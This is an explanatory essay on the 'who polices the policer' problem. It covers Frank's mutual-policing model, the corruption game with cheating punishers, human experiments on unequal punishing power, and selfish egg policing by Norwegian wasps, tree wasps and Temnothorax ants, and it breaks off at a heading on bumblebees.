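# Self-interested enforcers and the problem of who polices the policer

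## Why groups need enforcers, and why enforcers raise a new problem

A Norwegian wasp worker sometimes eats another worker's egg and then lays her own in the emptied cell. Bonckaert, Tofilski and colleagues (2010), in *Co-occurrence of three types of egg policing in the Norwegian wasp*, filmed egg-laying workers doing this in 4 of the 13 cases in which they ate a worker-laid egg.

The wasp is an enforcer with an interest of her own. An enforcer is any party that suppresses competition or cheating among the members of a group, and the policed are the members whose behaviour it restrains. Guards, factory owners and rulers are enforcers, as are insect queens that stop their workers from breeding. Companies that develop AI models are also enforcers. They train, modify and retire whole populations of AI systems and sell what those systems do. Nearly all of these enforcers can gain from their position.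 The problem of who polices the policer is the problem of what keeps such an enforcer useful to the group when it would gain more by abusing its position.

Groups need enforcers because their members also compete with one another. Wasp workers usually cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Workers that lay do little or no useful work in the colony (Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks, 2005, *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*). The colony therefore loses a forager each time a worker starts producing sons, and if many workers do so, the whole brood gets too little food.

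Repression of competition is any arrangement that stops members from gaining at each other's expense, so that they gain mainly when the group does. In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2003) ranks it with kin selection (the favouring of relatives) as one of the two main forces behind cooperation in the history of life. In a group of ten that shares its harvest equally, for example, one member can spend her day either taking five units from the others or adding ten units to the total. Taking gains her five units, while adding gains her only one, because the ten extra units are split among all ten members. If something prevents her from taking, adding to the harvest becomes her best option, even though her motives haven't changed.

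Some arrangements of this kind work without an enforcer. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each chromosome of a pair normally has an equal chance of being included, so it cannot do better than its partner and gains only if the animal has more offspring. Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, lists such randomisation alongside policing, punishment and sanctions as ways of repressing competition. Policing, in the broad sense, means actively repressing competition, for example by attacking or punishing rivals or destroying their eggs. The biologist Francis Ratnieks brought the word into the study of insect colonies, where workers often eat the male eggs that other workers lay. Selfish policing is policing by an individual that also does what it stops others from doing, as the Norwegian wasp does.

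### Frank's model of mutual policing

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked how early replicating molecules could have formed cooperative groups when parasites among them could take the benefits and contribute nothing. He gave every member of a group two traits, a tendency to compete and a tendency to police, and wrote the fitness of one member as

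w = [ā − ca + (1 − ā)(z/z̄)] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

- w is the member's fitness, meaning its reproductive success.
- z is how hard the member competes for a larger share of the group's resources, and z̄ is the average of z in its group.
- a is how much the member invests in policing, and ā is the group average, which is also the fraction of competition that policing suppresses.
- c is the cost to a member of each unit of policing.

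The left-hand bracket is the member's share. Policing makes the group divide a fraction ā of its resources evenly. Members compete for the rest, and each member's portion depends on how its z compares with the average. The member's own policing reduces this share by ca. The right-hand bracket is what the group produces. It would be 1 if nobody competed, and it falls by the amount of competition that policing fails to suppress.

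A member's own policing, a, appears in the expression once, with a minus sign. All the benefits of policing come through ā, which is the same for everyone in the group. Police in this model cannot keep what they confiscate, charge for protection, or remove a rival and take its place. Policing directly harms the member who does it, and that member benefits only by belonging to a group that works better.

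Policing can still evolve. In a population without it, fitness is (z/z̄)(1 − z̄), so a member that competes harder (higher z) gets a bigger share of a smaller total. If r is the member's relatedness to its whole group, counting itself, the two effects balance when (1 − r)(1 − z)/z = r, which gives z = 1 − r and an average fitness of r. If a member then starts to police a little, each unit of policing lowers its fitness by c times the group's output, or cr. Each unit also raises the group's average policing by r, and each unit of that average suppresses competition of 1 − r, so the member gains r(1 − r). Policing spreads when the gain exceeds the loss, or r < 1 − c. A cruder comparison gives the same condition, since members of a group without policing have fitness r and members of a group in which everyone polices fully have fitness 1 − c.

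In groups of four unrelated members, r is 1/4 because each member makes up a quarter of the group. Competition destroys three-quarters of the possible output, and policing can spread at any cost below 0.75. In groups of very close kin, with r at 0.9, members already restrain themselves, and policing must cost less than 0.1 to spread. The model therefore predicts more policing in groups whose members are less related.

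Kümmerli tested this prediction on the police forces of the 26 Swiss cantons. He replaced relatedness with an index of similarity among residents, based on each canton's population and its proportion of foreigners. In 2009, cantons with more similar residents spent less per head on police (a correlation of −0.54) and, once he controlled for that spending, had less crime (−0.81). Cantons that spent more on police had more crime, probably because more crime leads to bigger police budgets. When he compared changes between 2005 and 2007, crime tended to fall where spending rose (−0.44). The pattern fits the theory, but the index largely separates big urban cantons from small rural ones, which differ in many other ways. He also measured policing in francs spent, which leaves out anything the officers may have taken for themselves.

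Frank later found, in the 2003 paper, that policing need not make group members less competitive. If competing does not itself harm them, they may put more effort into it as policing rises, since part of the effort now goes into evading the police. Frank compares them to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure suits the depths but bursts it at the surface. If policing lapsed, such a group would do worse than one that had never had any. Another of his later results is that policing takes a smaller fraction of a strong member's resources than of a weak member's. Small differences in resources are enough for the strong to police much more and the weak to stop altogether. A few powerful members then do the enforcing, and the others would find these members the hardest to restrain.

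### Who pays for enforcement

If two members of a group compete equally hard but only one of them polices, they get the same share of the same output, and the one who polices is worse off by the resources that policing uses. Enforcement is therefore a contribution to the group like any other, and members can shirk it. Economists and biologists call this the second-order free-rider problem. A first-order free rider takes a share of the output without working, while a second-order free rider works but leaves the punishing of idlers to others. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, a study of public goods games, describes the provision of punishment as itself a collective act. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* explains that cooperators who do not punish gradually displace those who do, and that first-order free riders return once punishers are scarce.

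*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* recounts many solutions that theorists have proposed, including reputation, voluntary participation and the structure of social networks. Frank's answer is that better group output repays part of the cost of policing, though he grants that the repayment can be small in groups of strangers because it shrinks as r falls. In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) rebuilt his model with explicit genes and again found that selection among groups favours costly policing while selection within each group opposes it. They also found that police and non-police can coexist for a very long time, so a real population may never reach the state that Frank's equations predict.

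A more direct way to offset the burden of enforcement is to let the enforcer profit. *Selfishness as second order altruism* (2008) describes a strategy of behaving selfishly while punishing other selfish individuals, in which the gains from selfishness help make up for the losses from punishing. The wasp fits this description, since she removes another worker's egg and gains an empty cell and perhaps a son. In groups where nobody would enforce the rule for the common good, private gain may be why enforcement happens at all. But it also gives the enforcer a reason to keep breaking the rule herself, and Frank's expression has no term for that.

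### Relatedness in ants, bees and wasps

How much an insect enforcer gains depends on whose offspring survive. Relatedness is the chance, above the population average, that two individuals share a gene by descent. It is unusual in ants, bees and wasps because females have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, while males grow from unfertilised eggs and have only one set, from their mother.

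| Female | Male | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Her own son | 1/2 |
| Queen | A worker's son | 1/4 |
| Worker | Her own son | 1/2 |
| Worker | Her brother (the queen's son) | 1/4 |
| Worker | Her full sister's son | 3/8 |

A mother passes any given gene to a son half the time, which gives 1/2 for sons and, over two generations, 1/4 for the queen's grandsons. Half of a worker's genes came from her mother, and a brother has an even chance of carrying each of those, so her relatedness to him is 1/4. Full sisters are closer. Their father had one set of chromosomes and gave all of it to every daughter, so sisters share the paternal half of their genes for certain and the maternal half with a chance of one in two. That makes 3/4 between sisters, and half of it, 3/8, between a worker and her sister's son. (Frank's 2003 paper uses a scale on which the workers' figures are twice as large.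 The comparisons come out the same.)

On relatedness alone, a queen always does better by replacing a worker's son with one of her own. For a worker, it depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If the queen mated with only one, the worker is more closely related to other workers' sons (3/8) than to the queen's (1/4), so kinship gives her no reason to destroy their eggs on the queen's behalf. If the queen mated with more, many of the other workers are half-sisters, whose sons are related to her by only 1/8. With two males fathering equal shares of the workers, she is on average as closely related to workers' sons as to the queen's, and with more than two she is less closely related to them. But she is more closely related to her own son (1/2) than to any of these, so she can benefit from eating another worker's egg and laying her own in its place however often the queen has mated.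 Wenseleers and colleagues suggested calling this "corrupt worker policing", by analogy with officers who abuse their authority for personal gain.

### Juvenal's question and Plato's reply

The best-known statement of the problem is also about sex and paternity. In the Roman poet Juvenal's sixth *Satire*, written around the turn of the second century, friends advise a husband to bolt the door and keep his wife in. He answers, *sed quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, "but who will guard the guards themselves?" The wife plans ahead, he explains, and starts with the guards. Modern editors suspect that someone added these lines later. In 1899 an Oxford undergraduate, E. O. Winstedt, found a manuscript with another version, whose authenticity scholars still dispute. In that version, the guards keep quiet about the wife's affairs in exchange for sex with her. Much like the egg-laying wasp, they commit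 the offence they are supposed to prevent.

Plato took the opposite view some five centuries earlier. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that the guardians of the ideal city must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The remark is about drinking, but the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, reads it more broadly, as confidence that a city can trust its rulers to behave. Plato based that confidence on the guardians' education and a founding myth told to them, but neither helps with a guard who has already gone wrong.

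Hurwicz points out that Juvenal's question leads to a regress of guardians. If guards need guarding, a husband must hire a second set to watch the first, a third to watch the second, and so on without end. Nobody has an infinite supply of guards, so enforcement seems impossible, though Hurwicz was more optimistic.

### Four questions for any enforcer

Enforcers differ in ways that the regress ignores. One difference is what they gain by enforcing. Frank's police gain only their share of a better group result, while a laying wasp who eats her rivals' eggs may gain a son. Another is how exempt they are from their own rule, meaning how much lighter a penalty they face for breaking it than others would. The wasp may be only partly exempt, since she may still lose her own eggs to the queen.

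An enforcer's stake is the amount it gains or loses when the whole group does well or badly. A worker wasp's sons die with the colony, whereas a hired guard can look for another post. Finally, it matters who can detect the enforcer's abuses and remove it. The husband in Juvenal's satire could dismiss his guards, but he would first have to learn what they had done, and only his wife and the guards could tell him.

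## A game in which punishers may cheat

Police in Frank's model cannot profit from their position. The evolutionary biologist Omar Eldakar and his doctoral adviser, David Sloan Wilson, studied punishers who can, because they cheat as well as punish. In the simulations in *Selfish Punishment* (Eldakar, Farrell and Wilson, 2007), altruism and punishment evolved to be negatively correlated, so the individuals who punished cheats tended to be cheats themselves. Theorists had usually assumed that punishers were also good cooperators.

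A cheat can gain by punishing other cheats because he lives off cooperators, and other cheats reduce their number. Suppose that each cooperator in a group of ten produces one unit of benefit for every member. A lone cheat receives nine units and contributes nothing. If four of the nine cooperators start cheating too, he receives only five, so stopping them is worth up to four units to him. The remaining cooperators would gain the same four units, but they would bear the burden of punishing on top of the burden of cooperating, while a cheat bears only the first. In Scientific American's *Why it Pays for Cheaters to Punish Other Cheaters*, Eldakar advises a selfish individual among altruists to "make sure you're the only one". He gives the example of athletes who take steroids and condemn doping, since the drugs give them an edge only if their rivals stay clean.

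*Selfishness as second order altruism* (Eldakar and Wilson, 2008) models cheats who punish other cheats. As they become more common, they punish one another more, which limits their numbers, so cooperators can survive alongside them. According to a release from Binghamton University, where Wilson worked, the idea came from a study in which the people most likely to cheat were also the most likely to punish cheating.

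Both men saw limits to the theory. Wilson told Scientific American that the mix of cheats and cooperators the model produces is not necessarily the best one for the group, and he looked to competition between groups to restrain the punishers. He and Eldakar also found that selfish punishers become rarer as punishment becomes less of a burden on the punisher. If a little gossip is enough to keep a cheat in line, many people will gossip, and the group has less need of an enforcer who wants something in return.

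### Four strategies and two penalties

Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán added differences in power. In the corruption game, which they published in 2011 as *Power and Corruption*, individuals meet in pairs and each follows one of four strategies:

- A cooperator (C) cooperates and never punishes.
- A defector (D) cheats and never punishes.
- An honest punisher (H) cooperates and punishes anyone who cheats.
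- A cheating punisher (K) cheats and also punishes anyone else who cheats, including other cheating punishers.

An ordinary defector who meets a punisher receives a penalty p, while a punisher who cheats and meets another punisher receives a different penalty, q. The gap between p and q measures how far punishers are exempt from the rule they enforce.

When the gap is modest, cooperators and cheating punishers can coexist indefinitely. The cooperators behave because they would be punished too heavily for defecting, and the punishers accept the burden of punishing because they face lighter penalties when they cheat. *Egypt Week* (2011), a blog post by Úbeda's colleague Blages, explains that when the gap becomes large, cheating punishers overrun the population and cooperation disappears. In a university release, *Researcher finds power and corruption may be good for society* (2010), Úbeda said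 that law enforcers enjoy the benefits of a lawful society and that their reward for enforcing the law is being able to dodge it.

He and Duéñez-Guzmán argued from this that governments could "use corruption to the advantage of a society", and that cheating punishers should always face a lower penalty than anyone else.

Duéñez-Guzmán soon changed his mind. In *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (2012), he and Sadedin pointed out that the corruption game makes the wrong predictions about human societies. If corrupt enforcers hold crime down, places with more corruption should have less crime and greater wellbeing. But studies of real countries found that corruption goes with more crime, less trust and less investment. These correlations don't prove the game wrong, since poverty could cause both corruption and crime, but they are the opposite of what the game predicts.

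The mathematical analysis also explained little about honest enforcement, because Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán had set aside populations of only cooperators and honest punishers. In such populations, nobody cheats, nobody has to punish, and both strategies earn exactly the same. They excluded these populations because any small change in payoffs would tip the balance between the two strategies.

### A small payment to punishers

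Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin changed the game by having each cooperator make a small payment, e, to any punisher it meets. In human societies this could be a tax or a little extra status, since people tend to think more highly of those who show anger at injustice. The cooperator only has to recognise a punisher, for example by a uniform. It does not need to know the punisher's record, and it pays honest and cheating punishers alike.

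The table gives what the strategy in each row earns when it meets the strategy in each column.

| | C | D | H | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator (C) | r | −s | r − e | −s − e |
| Defector (D) | t | 0 | t − p | −p |
| Honest punisher (H) | r + e | −s − c | r | −s − c |
| Cheating punisher (K) | t + e | −c | t − q | −q − c |

- r is what each of two cooperating partners earns.
- t is what a cheat earns from a partner who cooperates, and it is larger than r.
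- s is what a cooperating partner loses to a cheat.
- c is the cost of punishing someone.
- e is the payment from a cooperator to a punisher, much smaller than c.

For instance, a cheating punisher who meets a cooperator takes t and collects e. When two cheating punishers meet, they gain nothing from each other and punish each other, so each loses q + c.

The population changes by replicator dynamics, a standard rule for both genetic evolution and imitation. If xᵢ is the share of the population that follows strategy i, then

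rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (average payoff of strategy i − average payoff of the whole population)

A strategy that earns more than the average becomes more common, and one that earns less becomes rarer. A state of the population is stable if a small number of players using any other strategy would earn less than the residents and die out. Three states can be stable in this game.

**Defection**, in which everyone is a defector, is always stable. Defectors earn 0 from one another. A lone cooperator among them would lose s, a lone cheating punisher would lose c, and a lone honest punisher would lose both.

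**Corruption** is stable when p > q + c. In a population of cheating punishers, each one loses q + c in every meeting, and anyone who stopped punishing would give up the exemption and lose p instead. Cooperators lose s + e to the cheats. If that is less than q + c, cooperators can spread, and the population settles into a mixture of cooperators and cheating punishers. If it is more, only the cheating punishers remain, and each earns −(q + c), which is worse than the 0 they would earn if all of them were plain defectors.

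**Honesty**, which the two biologists call righteousness, is stable when both p and q exceed t − r, the gain from cheating a partner who cooperates. Everyone is then an honest punisher and earns r. Second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave the punishing to others, earn slightly less, r − e, so the small payment removes them. If q is just under t − r, a population of honest punishers with a few cheating punishers can also be stable.

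### An example with three penalties

Let r = 2, t = 4 and s = 1, so the gain from cheating a cooperator is 2. Let the full penalty p be 6, the cost of punishing c be 2 and the payment e be 0.1. Only the penalty on cheating punishers varies.

| Penalty on cheating punishers (q) | Corruption: is q + 2 less than 6? | Honesty: is q more than 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, stable | No, unstable |
| 3 | Yes, stable | Yes, stable |
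| 5 | No, unstable | Yes, stable |

The honesty column can be checked against the payoffs. Among honest punishers, who earn 2 each, a cooperator would earn 1.9 and a defector 4 − 6 = −2. A cheating punisher would earn 4 minus the penalty q, which is 3, 1 or −1 at the three penalties. Cheating earns more than honesty only at the lightest penalty.

Under corruption, cooperators coexist with cheating punishers. When q is 1, both earn an average of about 0.37 if cooperators make up 47.5% of the population and cheating punishers 52.5%. A defector who joined this population would earn 4 × 0.475 − 6 × 0.525 = −1.25, and an honest punisher would earn −0.58, so neither can spread. When q is 3, cooperators make up 65% and the average payoff rises to about 0.9. A defector would earn 0.5, so defectors still can't spread.

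When q is 5, the two strategies would balance at about 74% cooperators, with an average payoff of 1.19. But a defector would earn 1.38, so defectors can spread. The heavier penalty has made cheating punishers too rare to deter them. Raising the penalty therefore increases cooperation in a corrupt society only up to the point where defectors can spread, after which the corrupt order breaks down.

Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán's earlier advice looks poor because honest societies earn 2 per head, more than twice as much as the better of the two corrupt societies. A lower penalty for punishers does keep corruption stable, and a corrupt society is still better off than one in which everybody defects.

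### Why history decides the outcome

At a penalty of 3, all three states are stable. Societies with identical laws can therefore end up with honest police, corrupt police, or no effective enforcement, depending on the population each started with.

Suppose that almost everyone is a cooperator, earning 2, when a few of each other type appear. Cheating punishers earn 4.1 and defectors 4, so both multiply quickly. Honest punishers earn 2.1 and cannot establish themselves before these two types do. Their only advantage over cooperators is the payment of 0.1, and punishing a single cheat lowers their payoff by 2, so they fall behind cooperators once cheating punishers and defectors together make up about 5% of the population.

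Defectors then compete with cheating punishers. Against a cheating punisher, a defector loses 6 and another cheating punisher loses 5. Against a defector, a cheating punisher loses 2 by punishing and another defector loses nothing. Each type therefore does better than the other when its own kind is common, and a small difference in starting numbers can decide which takes over. In Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's simulations, populations that began close to full cooperation always ended in defection or corruption.

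An honest population, by contrast, is very hard to corrupt. Simulations that began near honesty always stayed there if both penalties exceeded the gain from cheating, even when cheating punishers faced a much lighter penalty than defectors. The lighter penalty therefore greatly affects whether a society can escape corruption but has little effect once it has escaped.

The two biologists recommend escaping through a sudden, large change that makes penalties both harsh and equal. In simulations that began with nearly everyone a cheating punisher, up to 80% of runs ended in honesty, and the share was highest when p and q were about the same. They advise against punishing corrupt enforcers more severely than other offenders, because doing so lowers the chance of success.

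The payoffs suggest that the escape is harder than those simulations imply. In the simulations, punishing cost only 0.2, so honest punishers could spread almost as fast as cooperators while the cheats died out, and were numerous by the time defectors became a threat. But a corrupt society usually contains many cooperators already. In the example, raising q from 3 to 5 moves such a society towards the mixture with 74% cooperators. Members of that mixture earn 1.19, while a rare honest punisher earns only 0.76 and a defector earns 1.38. Defectors therefore spread first, and the reform ends in general defection unless honest punishers were already common. A government in that position would need to recruit honest enforcers before cracking down on the corrupt ones.

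Honesty also depends on cooperators continuing to pay. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin considered cooperators who refuse. They earn the same as honest punishers when nobody cheats, so they can become more common by chance. Once no paying cooperators remain, the original corruption game returns and honesty is lost. If punishers lose standing by punishing, so that e is negative, honesty is never stable.

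A different model supports the link between exemption and corruption. In *Hypocrisy and Corruption*, Eldakar, Kammeyer and colleagues (2018) let individuals vary in how easily they could punish others and escape punishment themselves. With large differences in power, a selfish minority kept the rest of the population altruistic. With smaller differences, altruists did the punishing collectively.

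### Experiments with unequal punishing power

In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had 120 people in London play a game much like the one in these models. Pairs played 50 rounds, and players could sit out any round. Each player earned 1 unit if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator lost 2. After each round, either player could spend one unit to punish the other. Punishment by a weak player cost the target one unit, and punishment by a strong player cost it four. Everyone played one game against a partner of equal strength and one against a partner of different strength.

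The unequal pairs met the conditions for corruption but not those for honesty. Defecting on a cooperator gained a player 2. A strong player could impose a fine of 4, more than enough to cancel that gain, but a weak player could impose a fine of only 1. Strong players should therefore have cheated and punished while weak players cooperated. In fact, strong players cooperated in 78% of rounds, about as often as weak players (77%).

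Some strong players behaved as cheating punishers. In unequal pairs, strong players who had defected punished a partner's defection 27% of the time, compared with 11% for weak players who had defected. But strong players punished defection more often when they had cooperated, 59% of the time.

Punishment by a player who had also defected had no meaningful effect on what the target did next, and punishment by a cooperator worked no better. Defectors responded instead to whether their partner had cooperated. They cooperated in the next round 48% of the time if the partner had cooperated and 10% of the time if the partner had defected. In pairs of strong players, punishment by a cooperator made defectors less likely to cooperate afterwards: 22% did so, against 71% when the partner had let the defection pass. Players sometimes took revenge on strong punishers but never on weak ones, though there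 were only 107 chances to do so.

One possible explanation was that players could only cooperate fully or not at all, so a punished player could not cooperate just a little more. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016), in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, therefore let another 120 people choose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Both partners earned one unit for each second until the shorter choice ran out, and whoever had chosen the shorter time received a bonus of six. Strong players could now impose a fine of six. Punishment still did not lead its targets to cooperate more, and it still provoked retaliation. But players who had cooperated less than a strong partner finished the round ahead even after paying the fine, so anyone who mainly wanted to beat the other player had little reason to change.

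In both experiments, people cooperated more with a strong partner than with a weak one. In the second experiment, weak players' median choice was 2.5 seconds with a weak partner and 3.3 seconds with a strong one. Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of a heavy fine may deter people even though the fine itself does not reform them.

These results count against the idea that a powerful cheat can police a weaker partner, but they are a limited test of the corruption game. Players in that game don't remember earlier rounds, whereas people who play the same partner 50 times can stop cooperating if that partner cheats. That option is less useful in a large group, because withdrawing also hurts the members who did nothing wrong.

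Experiments with a single designated punisher more closely resemble a police force. Hoeft and Mill (2024), in *Abuse of power*, gave one member of each group the sole power to punish in a public goods game, in which members decide how much to contribute to a common pot. They defined abuse as using that power for personal gain and found a great deal of it in every version. Punishers with more power abused it more as time went on. Making contributions visible reduced abuse only when the punisher was powerful. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* reports five psychological studies in which powerful people were also more hypocritical. In the first, they condemned other people's cheating more than the powerless did and cheated more themselves. But people who held power illegitimately judged themselves more strictly than they judged others.

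A single punisher is not always worse than many. In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, central authorities did not punish members who contributed more than average, but members who could punish one another sometimes did. However, giving one person the power to punish did not raise contributions.

How the punisher gets the job seems to matter more. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could hand their punishing power to others. Cooperators who did not want to punish gave it to people willing to do so in the group's interest, and these groups sustained cooperation where groups with fixed, dispersed power failed. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that groups left punishing to their strongest member without discussing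 it, and that this member punished even at a net loss. Some people, then, will enforce a rule without the discount that the corruption game offers them. But in *Self-serving reward and punishment*, third parties who earned more when the person they were judging earned more saw selfish behaviour in 11 cases, and in nearly half of them chose their own gain over punishing it.

### Models that change the result

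The corruption game leaves out people who punish cooperators. Strong players in the second London experiment did this in about 16% of the rounds in which their partner had cooperated more than they had. Theorists call this antisocial punishment, and *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) reviews the damage it can do. In public goods experiments in several societies, it was harsher where civic norms and the rule of law were weaker, and in some groups it cancelled all the benefit of punishment. Evolutionary models can produce the same failure when they allow every kind of punishment, not just punishment of defectors. The 2025 model applies the idea to politics, with a public that can refuse to punish people who disrupt democratic institutions and can penalize those who defend them. Honesty then leaves an enforcer worse off, much as if the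 payment e in Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's game had turned negative.

People in the London games cooperated mostly because their partners did, which biologists call direct reciprocity. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* finds that unequal power also undermines this kind of cooperation, which doesn't need punishers. The London results don't show such an effect. In the first experiment, unequal pairs cooperated in 77–78% of rounds, midway between pairs of weak players (70%) and pairs of strong ones (84%).

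Eldakar's cheats protect cooperators by attacking other cheats, but cheats can also protect them without punishing anyone. In the model in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026), a stable minority of defectors competes with more harmful freeloaders and antisocial types, and so keeps them from invading. *Supervised cooperation on interdependent public goods games* (2024) separates the enforcers from the players. Referees watch the game from outside, and the corrupt ones keep silent for a bribe.

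*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) shows that penalising enforcers can reduce cooperation. Its model adds an outside institution to a population of defectors and two kinds of enforcer, one that punishes and one that rewards. Cooperation was highest when the institution penalised only defectors. When it penalised the punishing enforcers, alone or together with the rewarding ones, cooperation fell almost to zero, lower than with no institution.

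This is compatible with the stiff penalty that Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin want for cheating punishers. The institution in the 2026 model penalises enforcers whether or not they cheat, which makes punishing less worthwhile and drives out honest enforcers, whereas the penalty q in the corruption game falls only on punishers who cheat. Imposing q requires someone to tell cheating punishers from honest ones, and the corruption game assumes that every punisher can do so immediately and without error.

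## Wasps and ants that destroy rivals' eggs and lay their own

The corruption game assumes instant detection, and detection in tree wasps comes close to that. Half of the workers' eggs disappear within 40 minutes, while nearly all of the queen's eggs survive.

Wenseleers and colleagues measured this in eight nests from bird boxes around Sheffield, each with one queen and 37 to 184 workers. They emptied the comb in which a colony rears its males and young queens, put it back above an infrared camera, and filmed each colony for two eight-hour sessions to see who laid eggs and who ate them. Most earlier researchers had moved eggs or egg-laying workers between colonies, whereas these wasps were dealing with their own nestmates.

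Workers laid 237 eggs and queens laid 222. Many of the queens' eggs were female, so workers laid about half of the male ones. Sixteen hours after the start of each trial, 9% of the workers' eggs remained, compared with 96% of the queens', which explains why only about one adult male in ten is a worker's son. Wasps also attacked workers while they were laying. Of workers' 299 attempts to lay, other workers stopped 14% and the queen stopped 6%, but no worker stopped the queen from laying.

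The queen's share of the egg-eating depends on how it is calculated. Wenseleers and colleagues put it at 49% in their abstract and 51% in their results, with workers doing the rest. Their colony-by-colony counts support the abstract, averaging 49.3%. That average gives every colony the same weight, including one whose workers laid only two eggs, both of which the queen ate. If every egg counts equally, the queen's share falls to 30%, because workers in the two busiest colonies laid 182 of the 237 eggs, and the queens there did only 10% and 23% of the eating. One queen probably can't keep up when so many workers are laying.

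The evidence for selfish policing came from the same two colonies. In five cases, a worker who attacked a laying nestmate had just laid an egg herself. The workers carried no individual marks, so in most other cases observers couldn't tell whether the attacker also laid eggs. Five cases are weak evidence, because so many workers in these colonies laid eggs that some of the attackers would be layers by chance. Wenseleers and colleagues offered corrupt policing as a hypothesis for others to test.

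### Marked workers in the Norwegian wasp

Bonckaert and colleagues tested this in a related species. They glued numbered tags to the workers in four colonies and filmed them for a total of 264 hours. On average, only four workers per colony, or 8% of the workforce, laid eggs.

Wasps ate 47 of the 102 eggs that workers laid. Queens ate 13 of them. Marked workers ate 21, of which egg-layers ate 13 and non-layers ate 8. Unmarked workers ate seven, and the wasps that ate the last six could not be identified on camera. Even if the unmarked workers that ate eggs were all non-layers, egg-layers would have eaten 46% of the eggs known to have been eaten by workers, far above their share of the workforce. But 13 eggs is a very small sample, and nine of them came from a single colony.

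The eater laid her own egg in only four of these 13 cells. The queen refilled another four, a different worker refilled one, and four were still empty when filming ended. These figures may understate how often egg-eating leads to a son. Wasp nests normally have few vacant cells, so a worker who wants to lay may have to clear one, but Bonckaert and colleagues had emptied the comb before filming, which left plenty of other cells to lay in.

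### Why the eater gains

The queens in these colonies had mated once or twice. On average, a worker was more closely related to other workers' sons (0.34) than to the queen's sons (0.25). Whether a worker gains by eating another worker's egg depends on who lays the next egg in that cell.

| Next egg in the cell | Worker's relatedness to it | Change from the egg she ate |
|---|---|---|
| Her own son | 0.50 | +0.16 |
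| Another worker's son | 0.34 | 0 |
| The queen's son | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| The queen's daughter | 0.67 | +0.33 |

Across the nine cells that wasps refilled, the eaters gained overall even if every egg the queen laid in them was male. The last row shows that non-laying workers also have a motive to remove male eggs. A worker who removes one before the colony has spent food on it may get a sister in its place. However, the table gives a male and a young queen equal value, and a queen usually takes more resources to raise.

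Egg-laying workers ate mostly workers' eggs, even though three-quarters of the eggs in these nests were the queen's. Only seven of the 20 eggs they ate were the queen's, compared with about 15 if they had chosen at random. Bonckaert and colleagues say this selectivity distinguishes selfish policing from plain rivalry. Selective eaters mainly hurt other laying workers, whereas rivals who only wanted an empty cell would eat whichever egg was nearest and hurt the queen as much as each other.

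Genetic self-interest can lead a worker to eat other workers' eggs and spare the queen's, even if she has no loyalty to the queen. In the tree wasp, about 62% of the eggs a queen lays in the large cells are female. A worker who can recognise a queen's egg but not its sex is therefore related to it by about 0.52 on average, compared with 0.34 for another worker's egg, so she loses less genetically by eating the worker's egg.

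Self-interest also limits how thoroughly an egg-laying worker polices, because if she ate every worker's egg she found, she would destroy some of her own. Bonckaert and colleagues identified both the layer and the eater of ten eaten eggs, and the eater had laid only two of them. Workers sparing their own eggs may be one reason why 56% of workers' eggs in the Norwegian wasp survived their first day.

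### Attacks on egg-layers in an ant

In the ant *Temnothorax unifasciatus*, the enforcer's reward comes later, if at all. Workers don't reproduce in undisturbed colonies with a queen, so researchers induce them to by splitting a colony in two. Within a day or two, workers in the queenless half start biting and boxing one another with their antennae. A few become dominant and begin to lay. When researchers reunite the halves, certain workers attack the new layers. These attackers tend to be the ones that become fertile if the queen is later removed, so they may be protecting their own place in the succession. Workers do not seem to police eggs. In one experiment, they did not single out worker-laid eggs introduced alongside queen-laid ones.

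Brunner (2010), in *Regulation of worker reproduction in ants*, suspected that splitting a colony causes some of the fighting. If workers already have ranks under the queen, a split leaves some high-ranking workers in her half, where they don't lay. Lower-ranking workers take over the other half and become fertile. When the halves are reunited, the two groups fight over rank as well as to punish workers for becoming fertile.

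To separate the two, she marked the workers of 16 colonies with fine copper wire. She split eight of the colonies in half and took only the queen from the other eight, which left the workers together. Some workers began to lay in both groups, and she then restored the colonies. Workers attacked the layers much more severely in the colonies she had split, even though the layers in both groups had done the same thing. Ranks do seem to exist under the queen, since in five of seven colonies the workers that later became dominant had already been in contact with her more often than others. Some of the aggression in earlier splitting experiments was therefore probably about rank. Dijkstra (2010) lists this ant among the species whose workers do not police at all.

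A high rank may be worth fighting for. Giehr, Wallner and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial direct fitness gains of workers in a highly eusocial ant*, collected 682 colonies of a closely related species, *Temnothorax crassispinus*, and traced the parentage of males in some of them. In natural colonies with a queen, at least a fifth of the males were not her sons. Most of these seemed to be sons of unrelated workers that had probably drifted in from other nests. The average worker produces only about 0.1% of the males, but Giehr and colleagues think that even this small chance of having sons could explain why ant workers compete for rank and police selfishly. Policing also seems to work badly in *T. crassispinus*.

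### Bumblebees and the origin of policing

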